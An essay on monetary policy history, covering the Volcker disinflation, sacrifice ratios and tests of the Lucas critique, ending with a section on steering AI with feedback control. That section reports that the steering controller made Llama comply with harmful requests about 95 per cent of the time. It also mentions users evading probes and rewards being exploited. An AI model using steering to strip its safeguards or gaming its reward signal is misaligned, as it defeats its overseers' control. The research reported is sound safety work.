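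In *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve* (2006), Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that Goodhart's law explained much of the breakdown in the link between money and spending. He pointed out that the Federal Reserve had never systematically exploited that link, except perhaps to a degree from 1979 to 1982, and he blamed deregulation and new financial products. He also noted that people outside the United States held between half and two thirds of its currency, a cause that American policymakers could not control. On this evidence, a statistical relationship can collapse even if policymakers don't exploit it, so the collapse of a targeted measure does not by itself show that targeting caused it.

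### The predicted cost of ending inflation

Volcker's Federal Reserve targeted the quantity of bank reserves only from October 1979 to 1982, but it brought inflation down in that time. In 1978 Okun had surveyed six studies of the sacrifice ratio, the share of a year's output lost for each percentage point cut from inflation. The estimates ranged from 6 to 18 per cent, and he settled on 10. By that figure, lowering inflation from 10 per cent to 4 would mean losing 60 per cent of a year's output. The same year, Tobin called incomes policy (wage and price controls) "the only way out", according to *Historical Fiction* (2015), a blog post on the economists of the period.

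In *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, Sargent (1981) studied Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany in the early 1920s, where hyperinflation ended abruptly. In each country, the central bank was legally barred from making unsecured loans to the government, and the government brought its budget towards balance. Sargent argued that people stopped expecting inflation because they could see that its source had gone. He thought a government could end inflation quickly, with almost no loss of jobs, through a change of regime that people widely understood and agreed on.

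Lowering inflation without creating unemployment is easier in a hyperinflation than it would have been in America, because nobody signs a three-year contract in a currency that loses half its value in a week. Fischer (1984) reported in *Contracts, Credibility, and Disinflation* that 88 per cent of workers covered by officially recorded large union settlements from 1978 to 1980 had three-year contracts. Roughly half the labour force worked in establishments with some union members. John Taylor calculated that, with contracts like these, cutting wage growth from 10 per cent to 3 without creating unemployment would take four years, even if nobody doubted the policy.

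Gordon and King (1982), in *The Output Cost of Disinflation in Traditional and Vector Autoregressive Models*, estimated an output cost half as large as Okun's, mainly by including channels, often omitted from other models, through which monetary policy affects prices. They knew they were using past relations to predict a new regime, which Lucas had warned against. They defended this on the grounds that their inflation equation had stayed stable in earlier years despite considerable changes in monetary policy.

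### What the disinflation cost

Measuring the output actually lost requires a guess about how much the economy would have produced without the recession. Ball (1994), in *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?*, assumed that output was at its normal level when inflation peaked and again a year after inflation reached its low point. He drew a straight line between the two points and added up the shortfalls below it. By this method, American inflation fell by 8.8 points from 1980 to 1983, and the loss was about 16 per cent of a year's output. N. Gregory Mankiw had instead taken 6 per cent as the normal rate of unemployment. He counted 9.5 point-years of unemployment above that rate from 1982 to 1985 and doubled the figure to get a loss of 19 per cent, for a fall in inflation of 6.7 points.

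| Estimate | Cost of lowering inflation by one point (% of a year's output) |
|---|---|
| Okun, prediction of 1978 | 10 (range 6 to 18) |
| Gordon and King, prediction of 1982 | about 5 |
| Sargent, if people believe in the change | close to 0 |
| Mankiw, measured for 1981–85 | 2.8 |
| Ball, measured for 1980–83 | 1.8 |

Sargent was closer to the measured output loss than Okun was, although the recession was still painful, with unemployment above 10 per cent. Ball applied his method to 28 disinflations in nine countries and found an output loss in 27 of them. The loss per point of inflation was smaller in quick disinflations than in slow ones, and smaller in countries with more flexible wage contracts. The finding on speed supports Sargent against the older advice to reduce inflation gradually.

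Ball's method probably understates the output lost in some disinflations. It gives Britain in 1980–83 a sacrifice ratio of only 0.3, although British unemployment more than doubled and was still above 11 per cent in 1986. If a recession damages an economy for years, output is still depressed a year after inflation reaches its low point, but Ball's straight trend line treats that level of output as normal. Ball acknowledged the problem and argued that it should affect the ranking of the episodes less than the size of their ratios.

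### Comparing American states

Nakamura (2022), in *Inflation*, gives two possible explanations for why the disinflation took less unemployment. Perhaps the Phillips curve was steep in 1980, so that high unemployment lowered inflation quickly, and became flat later. Or perhaps it was always fairly flat, and Volcker lowered inflation mainly by changing what people expected. We cannot tell from national figures which is right, because expectations and unemployment were changing at the same time.

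Hazell, Herreno and colleagues (2022), in *The slope of the Phillips Curve*, compared states. In a stripped-down version of their reasoning, inflation in a state is

*π*(state) = *L* − *κ* · *u*(state) + national shocks

where *u* is the state's unemployment, *κ* is the slope and *L* is the inflation that people expect in the long run. *L* depends on the Federal Reserve, so it is the same in Texas and Illinois. Subtracting one state's equation from the other's removes *L* and the national shocks:

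*π*(Texas) − *π*(Illinois) = −*κ* · [*u*(Texas) − *u*(Illinois)]

If unemployment rises by 3 points and inflation falls by 1 point in Texas relative to Illinois, *κ* is one third. A national rise of 5 points in unemployment would then lower inflation by less than 2 points. The comparison works only for things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals. Cars cost about the same in both states even when Texas is in a slump, so including them would make the curve look flatter than it is. Hazell and colleagues therefore used the detailed records behind the consumer price index to build new state price indexes for local goods and services, going back to 1978.

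The slides *Phillips Curve* (2021) report that the curve's slope was small even in the early 1980s and has declined only modestly since. They put the slope's direct contribution to the Volcker disinflation at only 2 percentage points and attribute most of the rest to a fall in long-run expected inflation.

That last step is less secure than the estimate of the slope. Comparing states removes everything that affected the whole country, so part of the fall they attribute to expectations could have had other national causes, such as the end of the caps on deposit rates. They looked at core inflation, which excludes food and energy, and this limits how much of the fall cheaper oil could explain.

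Even if inflation fell mainly because expectations changed, the recession may still have been necessary. Americans had heard presidents promise to end inflation before, and many may have believed it only after seeing the Federal Reserve keep interest rates high through mass unemployment. Fischer's model supports this reading. In the model, disinflation causes a smaller recession than the usual estimates when people believe an announcement at once, but the recession approaches those estimates when people learn slowly from what the central bank does.

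### What replaced fine-tuning

New Zealand adopted the first formal inflation target in 1990, and Canada followed in 1991. Britain adopted one in 1992, weeks after a currency crisis forced the pound out of the European exchange-rate system. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates but continued to set the target. If inflation is more than a percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to write the chancellor a public letter. The Federal Reserve did not announce its 2 per cent target until 2012.

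A public inflation target makes it easy for people to forecast inflation. *The Fed's Most Powerful Tool Is Your Belief* (Wolfers, 2026) describes someone who has no idea how the economy is doing but expects 2 per cent inflation because they know the central bank will do whatever it takes to get it. Firms and workers who think this way set prices and wages that help to produce 2 per cent inflation, and economists then call expectations "anchored". Central bank independence is meant to keep them anchored, because officials who do not face voters have less reason to give in to the temptation in Kydland and Prescott's argument, which is to raise employment through surprise inflation.

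An inflation target is also harder for banks and borrowers to get around. They can easily invent a deposit that falls outside M3, but a firm cannot easily charge more without raising a price that statisticians record. But when a central bank succeeds, its success becomes harder to study, as Phillips had seen in 1968.

Central banks still measure the economy, compare it with their goals and adjust policy. Goodfriend and King argue that the years after Volcker taught them to put stable prices first, because that was how they best stabilised output and interest rates. Orphanides estimates that the Federal Reserve gave the output gap about half as much weight after 1979 as before. The Federal Reserve also became more open. According to Goodfriend and King, until 1994 it deliberately obscured its role in setting short-term interest rates to avoid public blame when rates were high. Central banks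 now usually change interest rates by a quarter of a point at a time, which Wolfers attributes mostly to humility about how much anyone knows.

### Policy or luck

From 1984 to 2007 the American economy was unusually calm. James Stock and Mark Watson, in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (2002), calculated that the standard deviation of yearly output growth fell from 2.7 per cent in 1960–83 to 1.6 per cent in 1984–2001. They attributed only 20 to 30 per cent of the improvement to better policy. They attributed a similar share to identifiable good luck, such as milder commodity-price shocks, and the rest to smaller shocks that they could not identify.

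Estimates like these probably understate the effect of policy. A "shock" in a statistical model is any change the model did not predict, including a burst of inflation that begins because people lose faith in the central bank. If better policy made such bursts rarer, the improvement would be counted as luck. Countries that adopted inflation targets had low inflation afterwards, as Wolfers points out, but so did the United States before it announced a numerical target. The strongest evidence for luck is that inflation came back when large shocks did, even though central banks still had their targets and independence.

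### Inflation since 2021

The pandemic disrupted supply while governments supported incomes, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised energy prices. American consumer prices were 9.1 per cent higher in June 2022 than a year before. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve had said it would respond to shortfalls of employment but not to high employment as such, the kind of asymmetry Heller had warned about in 1966. It kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, then raised it above 5 per cent in little more than a year.

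By June 2023 inflation had fallen to 3.0 per cent, while unemployment was 3.6 per cent, the same as a year earlier. In 1980–82 a fall of that size came with the worst unemployment since the 1930s. Some of the rise in inflation would have reversed anyway, as one-off price jumps do. But in the 1970s inflation settled at a higher level than before after each peak, and anchored expectations are a good explanation for why it did not do so in 2023.

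Inflation has not returned to 2 per cent, however. Tariffs raised prices in 2025, and the war with Iran raised the price of oil in 2026. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that people were starting to treat 3 per cent as normal, and that the Federal Reserve might need to "shock people" out of the idea. Ma (2026), in *Fed governor admits people now think higher inflation is the new normal*, reports that Waller's evidence included a conversation with a businessman who had raised prices by 3 per cent because he thought customers would accept it. Federal Reserve staff had also warned that long-run inflation expectations might have become unanchored. Another governor, Lisa Cook, had voted in October for an immediate interest rate rise.

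The economist Robin Brooks thinks small interest rate increases would be for show. In *The Case Against Fed Rate Hikes* (2026), he argues that higher rates do nothing about supply shocks, and that if underlying inflation has also risen, the Phillips curve is so flat that only a recession would reduce that inflation. He thinks inflation expectations will fall once the jump in oil prices drops out of the yearly figures, because people mostly expect the inflation they have recently seen. A reader, Marcus Nunes, replied under the article that the curve looks flat only because the Federal Reserve kept spending steady. He added that if expectations follow actual inflation, waiting to raise rates is dangerous, since wages will follow too.

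The estimates from American states are consistent with Brooks's view of the slope, which was small even when Volcker was fighting inflation. But they also imply that most of Volcker's success came through expectations, the channel that Brooks dismisses. The Federal Reserve next meets on 8 and 9 December 2026, and in November traders expected a quarter-point rise in interest rates. Waller said that this could be enough if the Federal Reserve clearly signalled another rise in January, but its chairman, Kevin Warsh, opposes such signals because they limit policymakers' later choices.

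## Tests of whether behaviour shifts with policy: historical data and the laboratory

When Waller spoke of shocking people out of the idea that 3 per cent inflation is normal, he assumed that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Lucas had given good reasons to expect this and had calculated how large the shifts would be if households and companies fully understood a new policy, but he had not measured any. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes an argument about the evidence in Lucas's correspondence with Stanley Fischer. Fischer thought it remarkable that the critique had triumphed without detailed empirical support. Lucas answered in November 1981 that there was "a mountain of evidence", and Fischer replied that the evidence consisted of examples. The following year Lucas separated the question of whether shifting coefficients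 seriously damage a model's policy advice from the question of whether they explain the forecast errors of the 1970s.

### The Keynesian tests

Older Keynesians thought Lucas's side had to supply the proof. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud believed that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly, and he complained that nobody had tested Lucas's critique on recent changes in policy regime.

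Younger Keynesians ran the tests themselves, often using the Chow test. It compares how well one equation fits a whole period with how well two separate equations fit the years before and after a chosen date. If the separate equations fit much better, the coefficients have probably shifted.

Alan Blinder published a crude test in 1979 and a fuller one in 1988, based on the equation

*π*(*t*) = *A*(*L*)·*π*(*t*−1) + *f*(*u*(*t*)) + *e*(*t*)

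where *A*(*L*) is a set of weights on past inflation, *f* describes the effect of unemployment and *e* is chance. Past inflation stands in for expected inflation. If a more inflationary policy had changed how people forecast, the weights should have changed too. Blinder looked for breaks in quarterly American data from 1955 to 1987 and found none that were statistically significant.

This result fits poorly with Gordon's estimates, in which the weights on past inflation rose as he added later years. Sargent's argument also implies that the weights should rise when inflation becomes more persistent. Blinder's test may have been too weak to detect such a change.

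Olivier Blanchard (1984) tested whether the Phillips curve in the DRI model, a commercial forecasting model, shifted after Volcker's change of policy. He started with the model builders' 1978 estimate and re-estimated the equation with one more year of data at a time. The coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. Blanchard warned that this could mean either that people had gone on forming expectations in the old way or that expectations mattered little for wages. He then ran the same test on an equation linking long-term interest rates to short-term ones, and that equation did shift. John Taylor ran a similar test and found some instability in the Phillips curve, but at a very low level of significance, and he was inclined to distrust the result because his sample was small.

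Gordon and King first checked whether policy had changed. Using data from 1954 to 1980, they found a break in the growth of the money supply at the start of 1967 but none in their inflation equation. When they ended the sample in 1972, the break in money growth was no longer significant. Goutsmedt and colleagues count this as further evidence against the critique. But if a statistician in 1972 could not yet tell that policy had changed, workers and firms may not have known either, and then the critique does not predict a shift in their behaviour.

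In 1984 Bennett McCallum raised the related objection that Lucas's argument applies only to policy changes people believe in, so a costly disinflation may mean only that they doubted the Federal Reserve's resolve. He proposed no test. Unless someone measures belief separately, his objection can explain away any finding that behaviour stayed stable.

George Perry, Otto Eckstein and Benjamin Friedman concluded in the mid-1980s that ending inflation had reduced output by about as much as the equations of the late 1970s implied. That conclusion now looks wrong, because Mankiw and Ball later measured losses well below those predictions. Part of the difference may be luck, but Lucas would have expected the losses to be smaller than predicted.

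### Did shifting behaviour cause stagflation?

Keynesians had a better case on Lucas's second question. Eckstein fed six disturbances into the DRI model one at a time: higher energy prices, higher farm prices, changes in monetary policy, the devaluation of the dollar, price controls and their removal, and changes in taxes and spending. Only the energy shock raised both inflation and unemployment as they had risen between 1969 and 1974. In 1983 he ranked changes of policy regime "among the minor sources" of structural change and forecasting error. In a similar exercise on the Wharton model in 1976, Klein had found that a tax cut or spending increase produced the usual tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, but a rise in food or fuel prices raised both.

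These simulations show that a model can produce stagflation without any change in behaviour, but they cannot show that behaviour stayed the same, because they hold the coefficients fixed. Blinder argued that the main models fitted the 1970s fairly well once economists had added expected inflation and supply shocks, and Fischer pointed out that forecasters had underpredicted inflation in 1973 for a reason unrelated to Lucas's critique. Blinder wanted economists to treat the problem Lucas identified like other familiar faults in statistical work, which matter a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others.

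### A test that could hardly fail

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay. They classified each by its type, the context in which it cited Lucas and the evidence it offered. They found virtually no evidence that substantiated the critique, and numerous studies that, in their view, refuted it.

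The refutations used a test of what econometricians call super exogeneity. Suppose one equation describes how much money people hold, given their incomes and the interest rate, and another describes how the central bank sets the interest rate. If a policy change breaks the second equation but not the first, people's demand for money evidently did not depend on the central bank's rule. Ericsson and Irons illustrated this with British money demand. In effect, they tested whether the relation had survived past policy changes, which does not guarantee that it will survive a new kind of change.

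Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, examined whether the test could detect shifts in behaviour when the critique was true. He simulated an economy in which people look ahead, so a change in the central bank's rule must change their behaviour. The rule changed unexpectedly halfway through the data, and the test compared the money-demand and consumption equations from the two halves. The shifts were large enough to matter, but the test could not reliably detect them in samples as short as economists usually have. According to Mollick's encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique*, Lindé had given the test the best possible conditions.

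Suppose a coefficient is estimated separately on each half of the data, with a standard error of 0.10 each time. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of about 0.14, and the usual test detects a break only if they differ by about 0.28 or more. If the true shift is 0.14, the test detects it in about one sample in six. The shift must be about 0.40 for the test to detect it four times in five. Even many correctly done studies that found no break are therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

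### How large are the shifts?

Low power explains why a test misses a shift, but not how big the shift was. Rudebusch (2002) tried to measure its size in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*. He started from the puzzle that estimates of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rule change markedly around 1980, yet simple equations that predict output and inflation from their own past values often look stable.

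In the simplest version of his model, the share of an output gap that carries over to the next period is

[*βy*(1 − *μy*) − *βr*·*μr*·(*gπ* − 1)·*αy*/(1 − *μπ*)] / (1 − *βy*·*μy* + *βr*·*μr*·*gy*)

The central bank raises its interest rate by *gπ* for each point of inflation and by *gy* for each point of the output gap. The three *μ* terms are the weights that people put on forecasts, as opposed to past experience, when they set spending (*μy*), judge real interest rates (*μr*) and set prices (*μπ*). The other terms describe the economy: *βy* is the persistence of output, *βr* its sensitivity to interest rates, and *αy* the effect of output on inflation. The Lucas critique operates entirely through the *μ* terms, because if they are all zero, *gπ* and *gy* drop out and the share is *βy* whatever the bank does.

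The table gives the share for a weak rule (*gπ* = 1.1, *gy* = 0.5) and a strong one (*gπ* = 2.5, *gy* = 1), in both cases with Rudebusch's values of 0.95 for *βy* and 0.1 for *αy*. He chose the rules to differ about as much as estimates of the Federal Reserve's rule before and after Volcker.

| Weight on forecasts (*μπ*, *μy*, *μr*) | Weak rule, *βr* = 0.1 | Strong rule, *βr* = 0.1 | Weak rule, *βr* = 0.2 | Strong rule, *βr* = 0.2 |
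|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Modest (0.3, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Large (0.5, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Extreme (0.8, 0.8, 0.9) | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

An economist who estimated the share under the weak rule and used it to predict the effects of the strong rule would be nearly right in the second row and badly wrong in the last. Rudebusch considers the last row implausible. Published estimates of the weight on expected inflation range from 0 to 0.6, and most studies assume that the weight on expected output is zero.

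He then ran a fuller version with quarterly data. In it, monetary policy follows one rule for thirty years and another for the next thirty, and everyone recognises and believes the new rule as soon as it starts. He took the pairs of rules from three published studies of the Federal Reserve. In one of them, Taylor estimated that the Fed's interest-rate response to a one-point rise in inflation increased from 0.81 to 1.53 points. For each combination of rules and weights, he generated 5,000 artificial histories, fitted the simple backward-looking equations and applied a Chow test at the date the rule changed.

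When nothing changes, the test wrongly detects a break about 5 per cent of the time. When the rule changed and people looked ahead, it detected one in a median of 6 per cent of the histories, and in at most 15.8 per cent. Rudebusch argues that the test's weakness is only part of the reason, because the coefficients themselves barely moved. For example, the weights on past inflation add up to nearly the same total whichever rule the bank follows: the range across the rules is 0.04 with modest weights on forecasts and 0.18 with large ones. The result changed noticeably only when he made the economy more sensitive to interest rates, which is consistent with the last two columns of the table.

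Two of Rudebusch's choices limit how far the result applies to the 1970s. He left constant terms out of the equations, so a change in average inflation could not show up. He acknowledged the omission and called such a shift an obvious effect of the critique, but it is the effect Friedman and Phelps had warned about. He also had to alter two of the three published policy rules for the years before 1979. They had the Federal Reserve responding less than one for one to inflation, which leaves his model economy without a stable path, so he raised both responses to 1.1.

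Lubik and Surico kept the weak early rule. In their model, raising interest rates less than one for one with inflation leaves inflation open to self-fulfilling expectations, and a switch to a stronger rule changes both the coefficients and the size of the random errors. The standard tests assume that the size of the errors stays constant. When they allowed it to change, the tests found breaks in both artificial and American data. If the Federal Reserve's response was that weak in the 1970s, the critique has more support than Rudebusch's simulations suggest. Whether it was that weak is hard to settle, because estimates of the early response fall on both sides of 1, depending on the data and the years.

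Lindé reached the opposite conclusion to Rudebusch about the same type of backward-looking model. In *Monetary Policy Analysis in Backward-Looking Models*, he found instability large enough to matter economically when the central bank changed its rule for money growth. Rudebusch objects that Lindé's artificial economy belongs to a class of models that match actual business cycles poorly, and that money growth rules are hard to interpret for much of the postwar period. Both objections seem fair. But in the versions Rudebusch prefers, output and inflation follow their own past closely, so a new rule can change little.

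Models built from forward-looking decisions are not necessarily stable when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer compared them with backward-looking models across changes in monetary policy and found that some of the forward-looking models were less stable and fit the data less well.

### Predicting a new rule from past surprises

McKay and Wolf's method of combining the effects of past surprises avoids having to decide how forward-looking people are, because the measured effects already reflect people's forecasts. Suppose a new rule calls for rates one point higher this year and half a point higher next year. One kind of past surprise raised rates by 1 point in the first year and 0.2 in the second, and cut output by 0.4 per cent. Another left the first year's rate unchanged, raised the second year's by 1 point and cut output by 0.6 per cent. Adding 0.3 of the second surprise to the first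 gives the required path, so the predicted loss is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.58 per cent of output.

The measurements are imprecise, though, and Kitagawa and Martinalli show how much that can matter when a central bank chooses policy. In their exercise for 2006 and 2007, an official wants to keep output at its potential and inflation at 2 per cent. The official can treat the estimates as exact or average over all the values that are plausible given the data.

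Suppose first that the bank delivers its policy through a fresh surprise each quarter. If it treats the estimates as exact, it sets the interest rate at 15.2 per cent in the second quarter and 16.2 per cent in the seventh, whereas the actual rate peaked at about 5¼ per cent. The calculation relies very heavily on small apparent effects at certain horizons, which may be mostly noise. Averaging over the uncertainty in the estimates gives a smoother and more moderate path, in line with Brainard's advice about uncertain instruments. Its expected loss, a discounted sum of squared misses, is 55.3. The path that ignores uncertainty has an expected loss of 66.2, barely better than the 67.9 for the path the Federal Reserve followed.

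If the bank instead announces the whole path in advance, the official who treats the estimates as exact should cut rates below 3 per cent within a year. This reverses the earlier advice, although the data come from the same economy. The expected loss is 179.5, against 68.6 for the averaged path. Kitagawa and Martinalli could identify only three kinds of surprise, so they could fix expected rates in only three of the eight quarters. Central banks had also rarely made such announcements before 2008, so the data provide little evidence of their effects.

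Penalizing abrupt changes in the interest rate reduces the repeated surprises that Kitagawa and Martinalli found hard to believe, but the calculation still assumes that the model's coefficients stay fixed while the policy is in effect.

### People in the laboratory

Historical data can never show the same people living under two policy rules at once. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give similar groups different rules and pay participants for accurate forecasts. The payments are small, most participants are students, and the economies are a few equations on a computer, but outside events such as oil shocks don't confuse the result.

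Jasmina Arifovic and Thomas Sargent, in *Laboratory Experiments with an Expectational Phillips Curve* (2003), tested Kydland and Prescott's prediction that a government free to choose inflation each period will produce too much of it. One participant in each group played the government and set the inflation rate, apart from a small random error. The others played the public and forecast inflation. In most sessions the government eventually brought inflation close to zero, the rate it would have promised if promises were binding, although in some sessions inflation later rose again. This suggests that reputation can achieve much of what a binding rule would. The results are also consistent with a public that learns from recent experience, because the government had to keep inflation low for some time before people came to expect it.

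In Klaus Adam's *Experimental Evidence on the Persistence of Output and Inflation* (2007), small groups forecast inflation in an economy where their forecasts helped determine output and prices. Under rational expectations, a monetary shock would have had no lasting effect, but output and inflation moved in long, regular swings. Participants were using simple forecasting rules. Adam found that these were about the best rules of their simplicity when everyone else used them too, so participants had little reason to give them up.

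Damjan Pfajfar and Blaž Žakelj came closest to testing the critique directly, because they varied the policy. They had 216 students, in groups of nine, forecast inflation for 70 periods under four interest-rate rules. Three of the rules raised the interest rate by 1.35, 1.5 or 4 points for each point rise in the group's inflation forecast. The fourth raised it by 1.5 points for each point rise in actual inflation.

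Inflation varied less under the strongest rule than under the two weaker ones, which did not differ detectably from each other. Responding to actual inflation also worked better than responding to forecasts. Fewer than half of the students forecast in a way consistent with rational expectations. Most of the others relied on past data, and many of them assumed that the latest rise or fall would continue, an assumption that makes inflation less stable. Such destabilising habits were more common when the rule controlled inflation weakly.

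The students forecast differently under different policies, as Lucas argued, even though many of them were far from rational. Policy affected the inflation they saw, which influenced the rule of thumb they chose. Each group faced only one policy rule, so the experiment measures how much behaviour differs between regimes but not how quickly people adjust when the regime changes.

### What decides the size

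Blanchard's two results are still the clearest evidence on how quickly behaviour adjusts, because both relations were subject to the same change of policy. Long-term interest rates responded within a few years, while wage growth hardly responded. Bond traders can revise a forecast in minutes and lose money if they are slow, whereas a worker in the second year of a three-year contract can do nothing until it ends and loses little from a slightly wrong forecast. British banks also had a strong incentive to adapt and the freedom to do so, and they quickly moved business out of reach of the corset.

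The size of the change matters too. In Pfajfar and Žakelj's laboratory economy, moving the response from 1.35 to 1.5 made no detectable difference, but moving it to 4 did. Rudebusch found little effect from changes in a stable rule, whereas the hyperinflations Sargent studied ended almost at once after governments changed how they financed themselves.

An open change of regime can alter behaviour quickly if people believe it. In Leeper and Zha's simulations, however, a small, steady policy change shifted beliefs far more than a dramatic but brief one. Stability tests are also most likely to mislead when the change is small and steady, because the old relation keeps holding for a while.

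## Proposals to steer AI by feedback control

Engineers and policymakers have proposed steering AI much as postwar governments steered employment, by measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and adjusting. The proposals range from a calculation inside a single network to an act of Congress.

| Proposal | Target | Instrument | Measurement | Delay | Who can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
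| Steering a network's activations | Less toxic text, or some other trait | Numbers added inside the network | Average difference between two sets of examples | Almost none | Users, who can reword requests |
| Training on human feedback | Behaviour people approve of | The network's weights | A score that imitates human ratings | Until the next round of training | The model, and people whose preferences change |
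| A legal waiting period | Safety work that keeps up with capability | Permission to use a much stronger model in AI research | Risk assessments and outside tests | 60 to 90 days, after Congress has passed a law | Developers and their competitors |
| A compute threshold | Extra duties for the most dangerous models | Legal obligations | Calculations used in training | Little to measure, years to change the line | Developers |

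### Inside the model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Weights learned in training determine how each layer computes its activations. Traits such as toxicity often correspond roughly to a direction in the activations, so researchers can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. They do this by shifting the activations along that direction, a method called activation steering.

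To find the direction, they run the model on two sets of examples, say toxic and harmless text, average the activations for each set at every layer, and subtract one average from the other. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, pointed out that adding a multiple of this difference is proportional control, with the layer number in place of time. It therefore leaves a standing error whenever something keeps pushing the other way. They added the integral and derivative terms that Phillips had used in 1954:

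*u*(*k*) = *Kp*·*r*(*k*) + *Ki*·[*r*(0) + … + *r*(*k*−1)] + *Kd*·[*r*(*k*) − *r*(*k*−1)]

Here *r*(*k*) is the difference at layer *k*, *u*(*k*) is the correction, and the three *K*s are the gains. Suppose the difference is 4, 3 and 2 at the first three layers. With gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the correction at the third layer is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05, or 2.65.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that the proportional and integral terms together are stable if *q* + *M*·*h* is less than 1, where *M* is the most that any layer can magnify a change in the activations, *q* is the same figure after the proportional correction, and *h* is the size of the integral gain. With *q* at 0.7 and *M* at 1.5, the condition requires an integral gain below 0.2. Adding a small enough derivative term preserves stability. The proof treats each layer as roughly linear and everything else as a disturbance, and the integral term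 cancels only the part of that disturbance that the correction can reach.

In their experiments, integral gains of 0.05 to 0.1 worked best. Higher integral gains caused instability when the proportional gain was small, and a derivative gain of 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the instability.

They tested the method on 1,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text. A classifier judged 4.17 per cent of replies from Gemma 2, a small Google model, to be toxic without steering and 0.51 per cent with it. For Meta's Llama 3, the share fell from 5.80 to 0.72 per cent. A language model acting as judge rated more replies toxic, but steering still cut the share from 13.4 to 2.9 per cent for Gemma and from 15.0 to 4.4 per cent for Llama. With steering, scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama.

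Most of that improvement came from steering itself, since the best existing proportional method had already cut the classifier's figure to 0.68 per cent for Gemma and 1.21 per cent for Llama. Results varied between runs by about 0.2 percentage points for Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama. The controller also works when the target is harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to make a version of Llama comply with harmful requests, it succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the usual method.

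In the toxicity tests, the engineers calculated the corrections once from their examples and added the same numbers for every prompt. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a controller from earlier work that uses a probe to measure the trait from the activations as the model processes each text. If the reading is inside an allowed band, the controller does nothing. If the top of the band is 0.2 and the reading is 0.5, it makes the smallest change that brings the reading down to 0.2. Users can still look for wording that the probe misreads, but a network with fixed weights cannot learn to work around the correction, so engineering control theory needs less adapting here than elsewhere in AI.

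### Training and deployment

Developers shape most of a model's behaviour by changing its weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score well with the second. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a control loop in which the model is the system, human feedback is the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller.

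Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Safety researchers mostly report findings about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and rarely study whether one safeguard interferes with another. Perrier proposes an Alignment Control Stack with ten layers, from hardware and system software through training, outputs and reward to groups of interacting AI systems and society. At each layer, engineers would state what they measure, what they adjust and what they can guarantee to the layer above.

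A worked example links two of the layers:

*w*(*t*+1) = *w*(*t*) − *u*(*t*) + noise

*y*(*t*) = *c*·*w*(*t*) + noise

Training changes the weights *w* by an amount *u*, and a safety score *y* depends on the weights through *c*. The controller tries to keep the score near its target without making large changes. Under Perrier's assumptions, engineers can design the best estimate of the weights and the best correction separately, and the combination is still optimal. With a single weight, and equal penalties for deviations and corrections, the best controller removes 62 per cent of the deviation at each step. If the design overlooks a delay of two periods, the same gain makes the loop oscillate indefinitely.

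The guarantee requires a linear system, a known *c*, normally distributed noise of known size and a penalty that rises with the square of each miss. Economists made much the same assumptions when they calculated optimal policies in the 1970s. Perrier's *c* plays the same role as the coefficients that Lucas said would shift when policy changed. If training a model to raise its safety score changes how the score relates to the behaviour people care about, *c* depends on the controller.

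Perrier calls the example a toy and answers two objections. The first is that modern AI is too complex, and Perrier replies that control theory has methods for uncertain and partly hidden systems. The second is that any precise objective invites Goodhart's law. Perrier replies that this affects every kind of optimisation, and that robust methods can allow for attempts to game the objective. But robust methods protect against errors up to a size the designer has chosen, so they offer little protection against a loophole nobody has imagined. Perrier also models two AI systems as players whose best actions depend on each other, a kind of response that Kydland and Prescott accused control theorists of leaving out. Solving such a game requires knowing what each system is trying to achieve, and Perrier accepts that the equations may be too hard to solve.

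Amo Alonso and Pavone divide a model's operation into four nested loops, which run across the words of a text, through the layers, over the steps of producing an answer, and through exchanges with the outside world. They argue that training cannot cover every situation, so something has to measure and correct the model while it runs.

They also want certificates of what a model can be made to do. An engineer divides the possible outcomes into *Q* groups and runs the model repeatedly with randomly drawn instructions. The number of runs needed is the larger of *Q* and log(*δ*/*Q*)/log(1−*ε*), where *δ* is the accepted chance of missing any group that occurs with probability at least *ε*. With 20 groups, *δ* at 5 per cent and *ε* at 1 per cent, about 600 runs are enough for the engineer to be 95 per cent confident of having seen every group that such instructions produce at least 1 per cent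 of the time.

Amo Alonso and Pavone report a test of this kind on a small Google model, which users tried to steer towards more or less formal writing. After five rounds of correction, the results attainable from at least 90 per cent of starting prompts covered barely half the range. They say such a certificate does not depend on a particular distribution of prompts. That claim seems too strong, because the 90 per cent refers to a chosen distribution, and someone searching for a weakness does not draw instructions at random.

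They consider the loop with the outside world the hardest to govern. A supervisor sees only what the model does and can respond only with another message. The reward used in training is an imperfect sensor that can go out of date or be exploited. They would make this loop the last line of defence.

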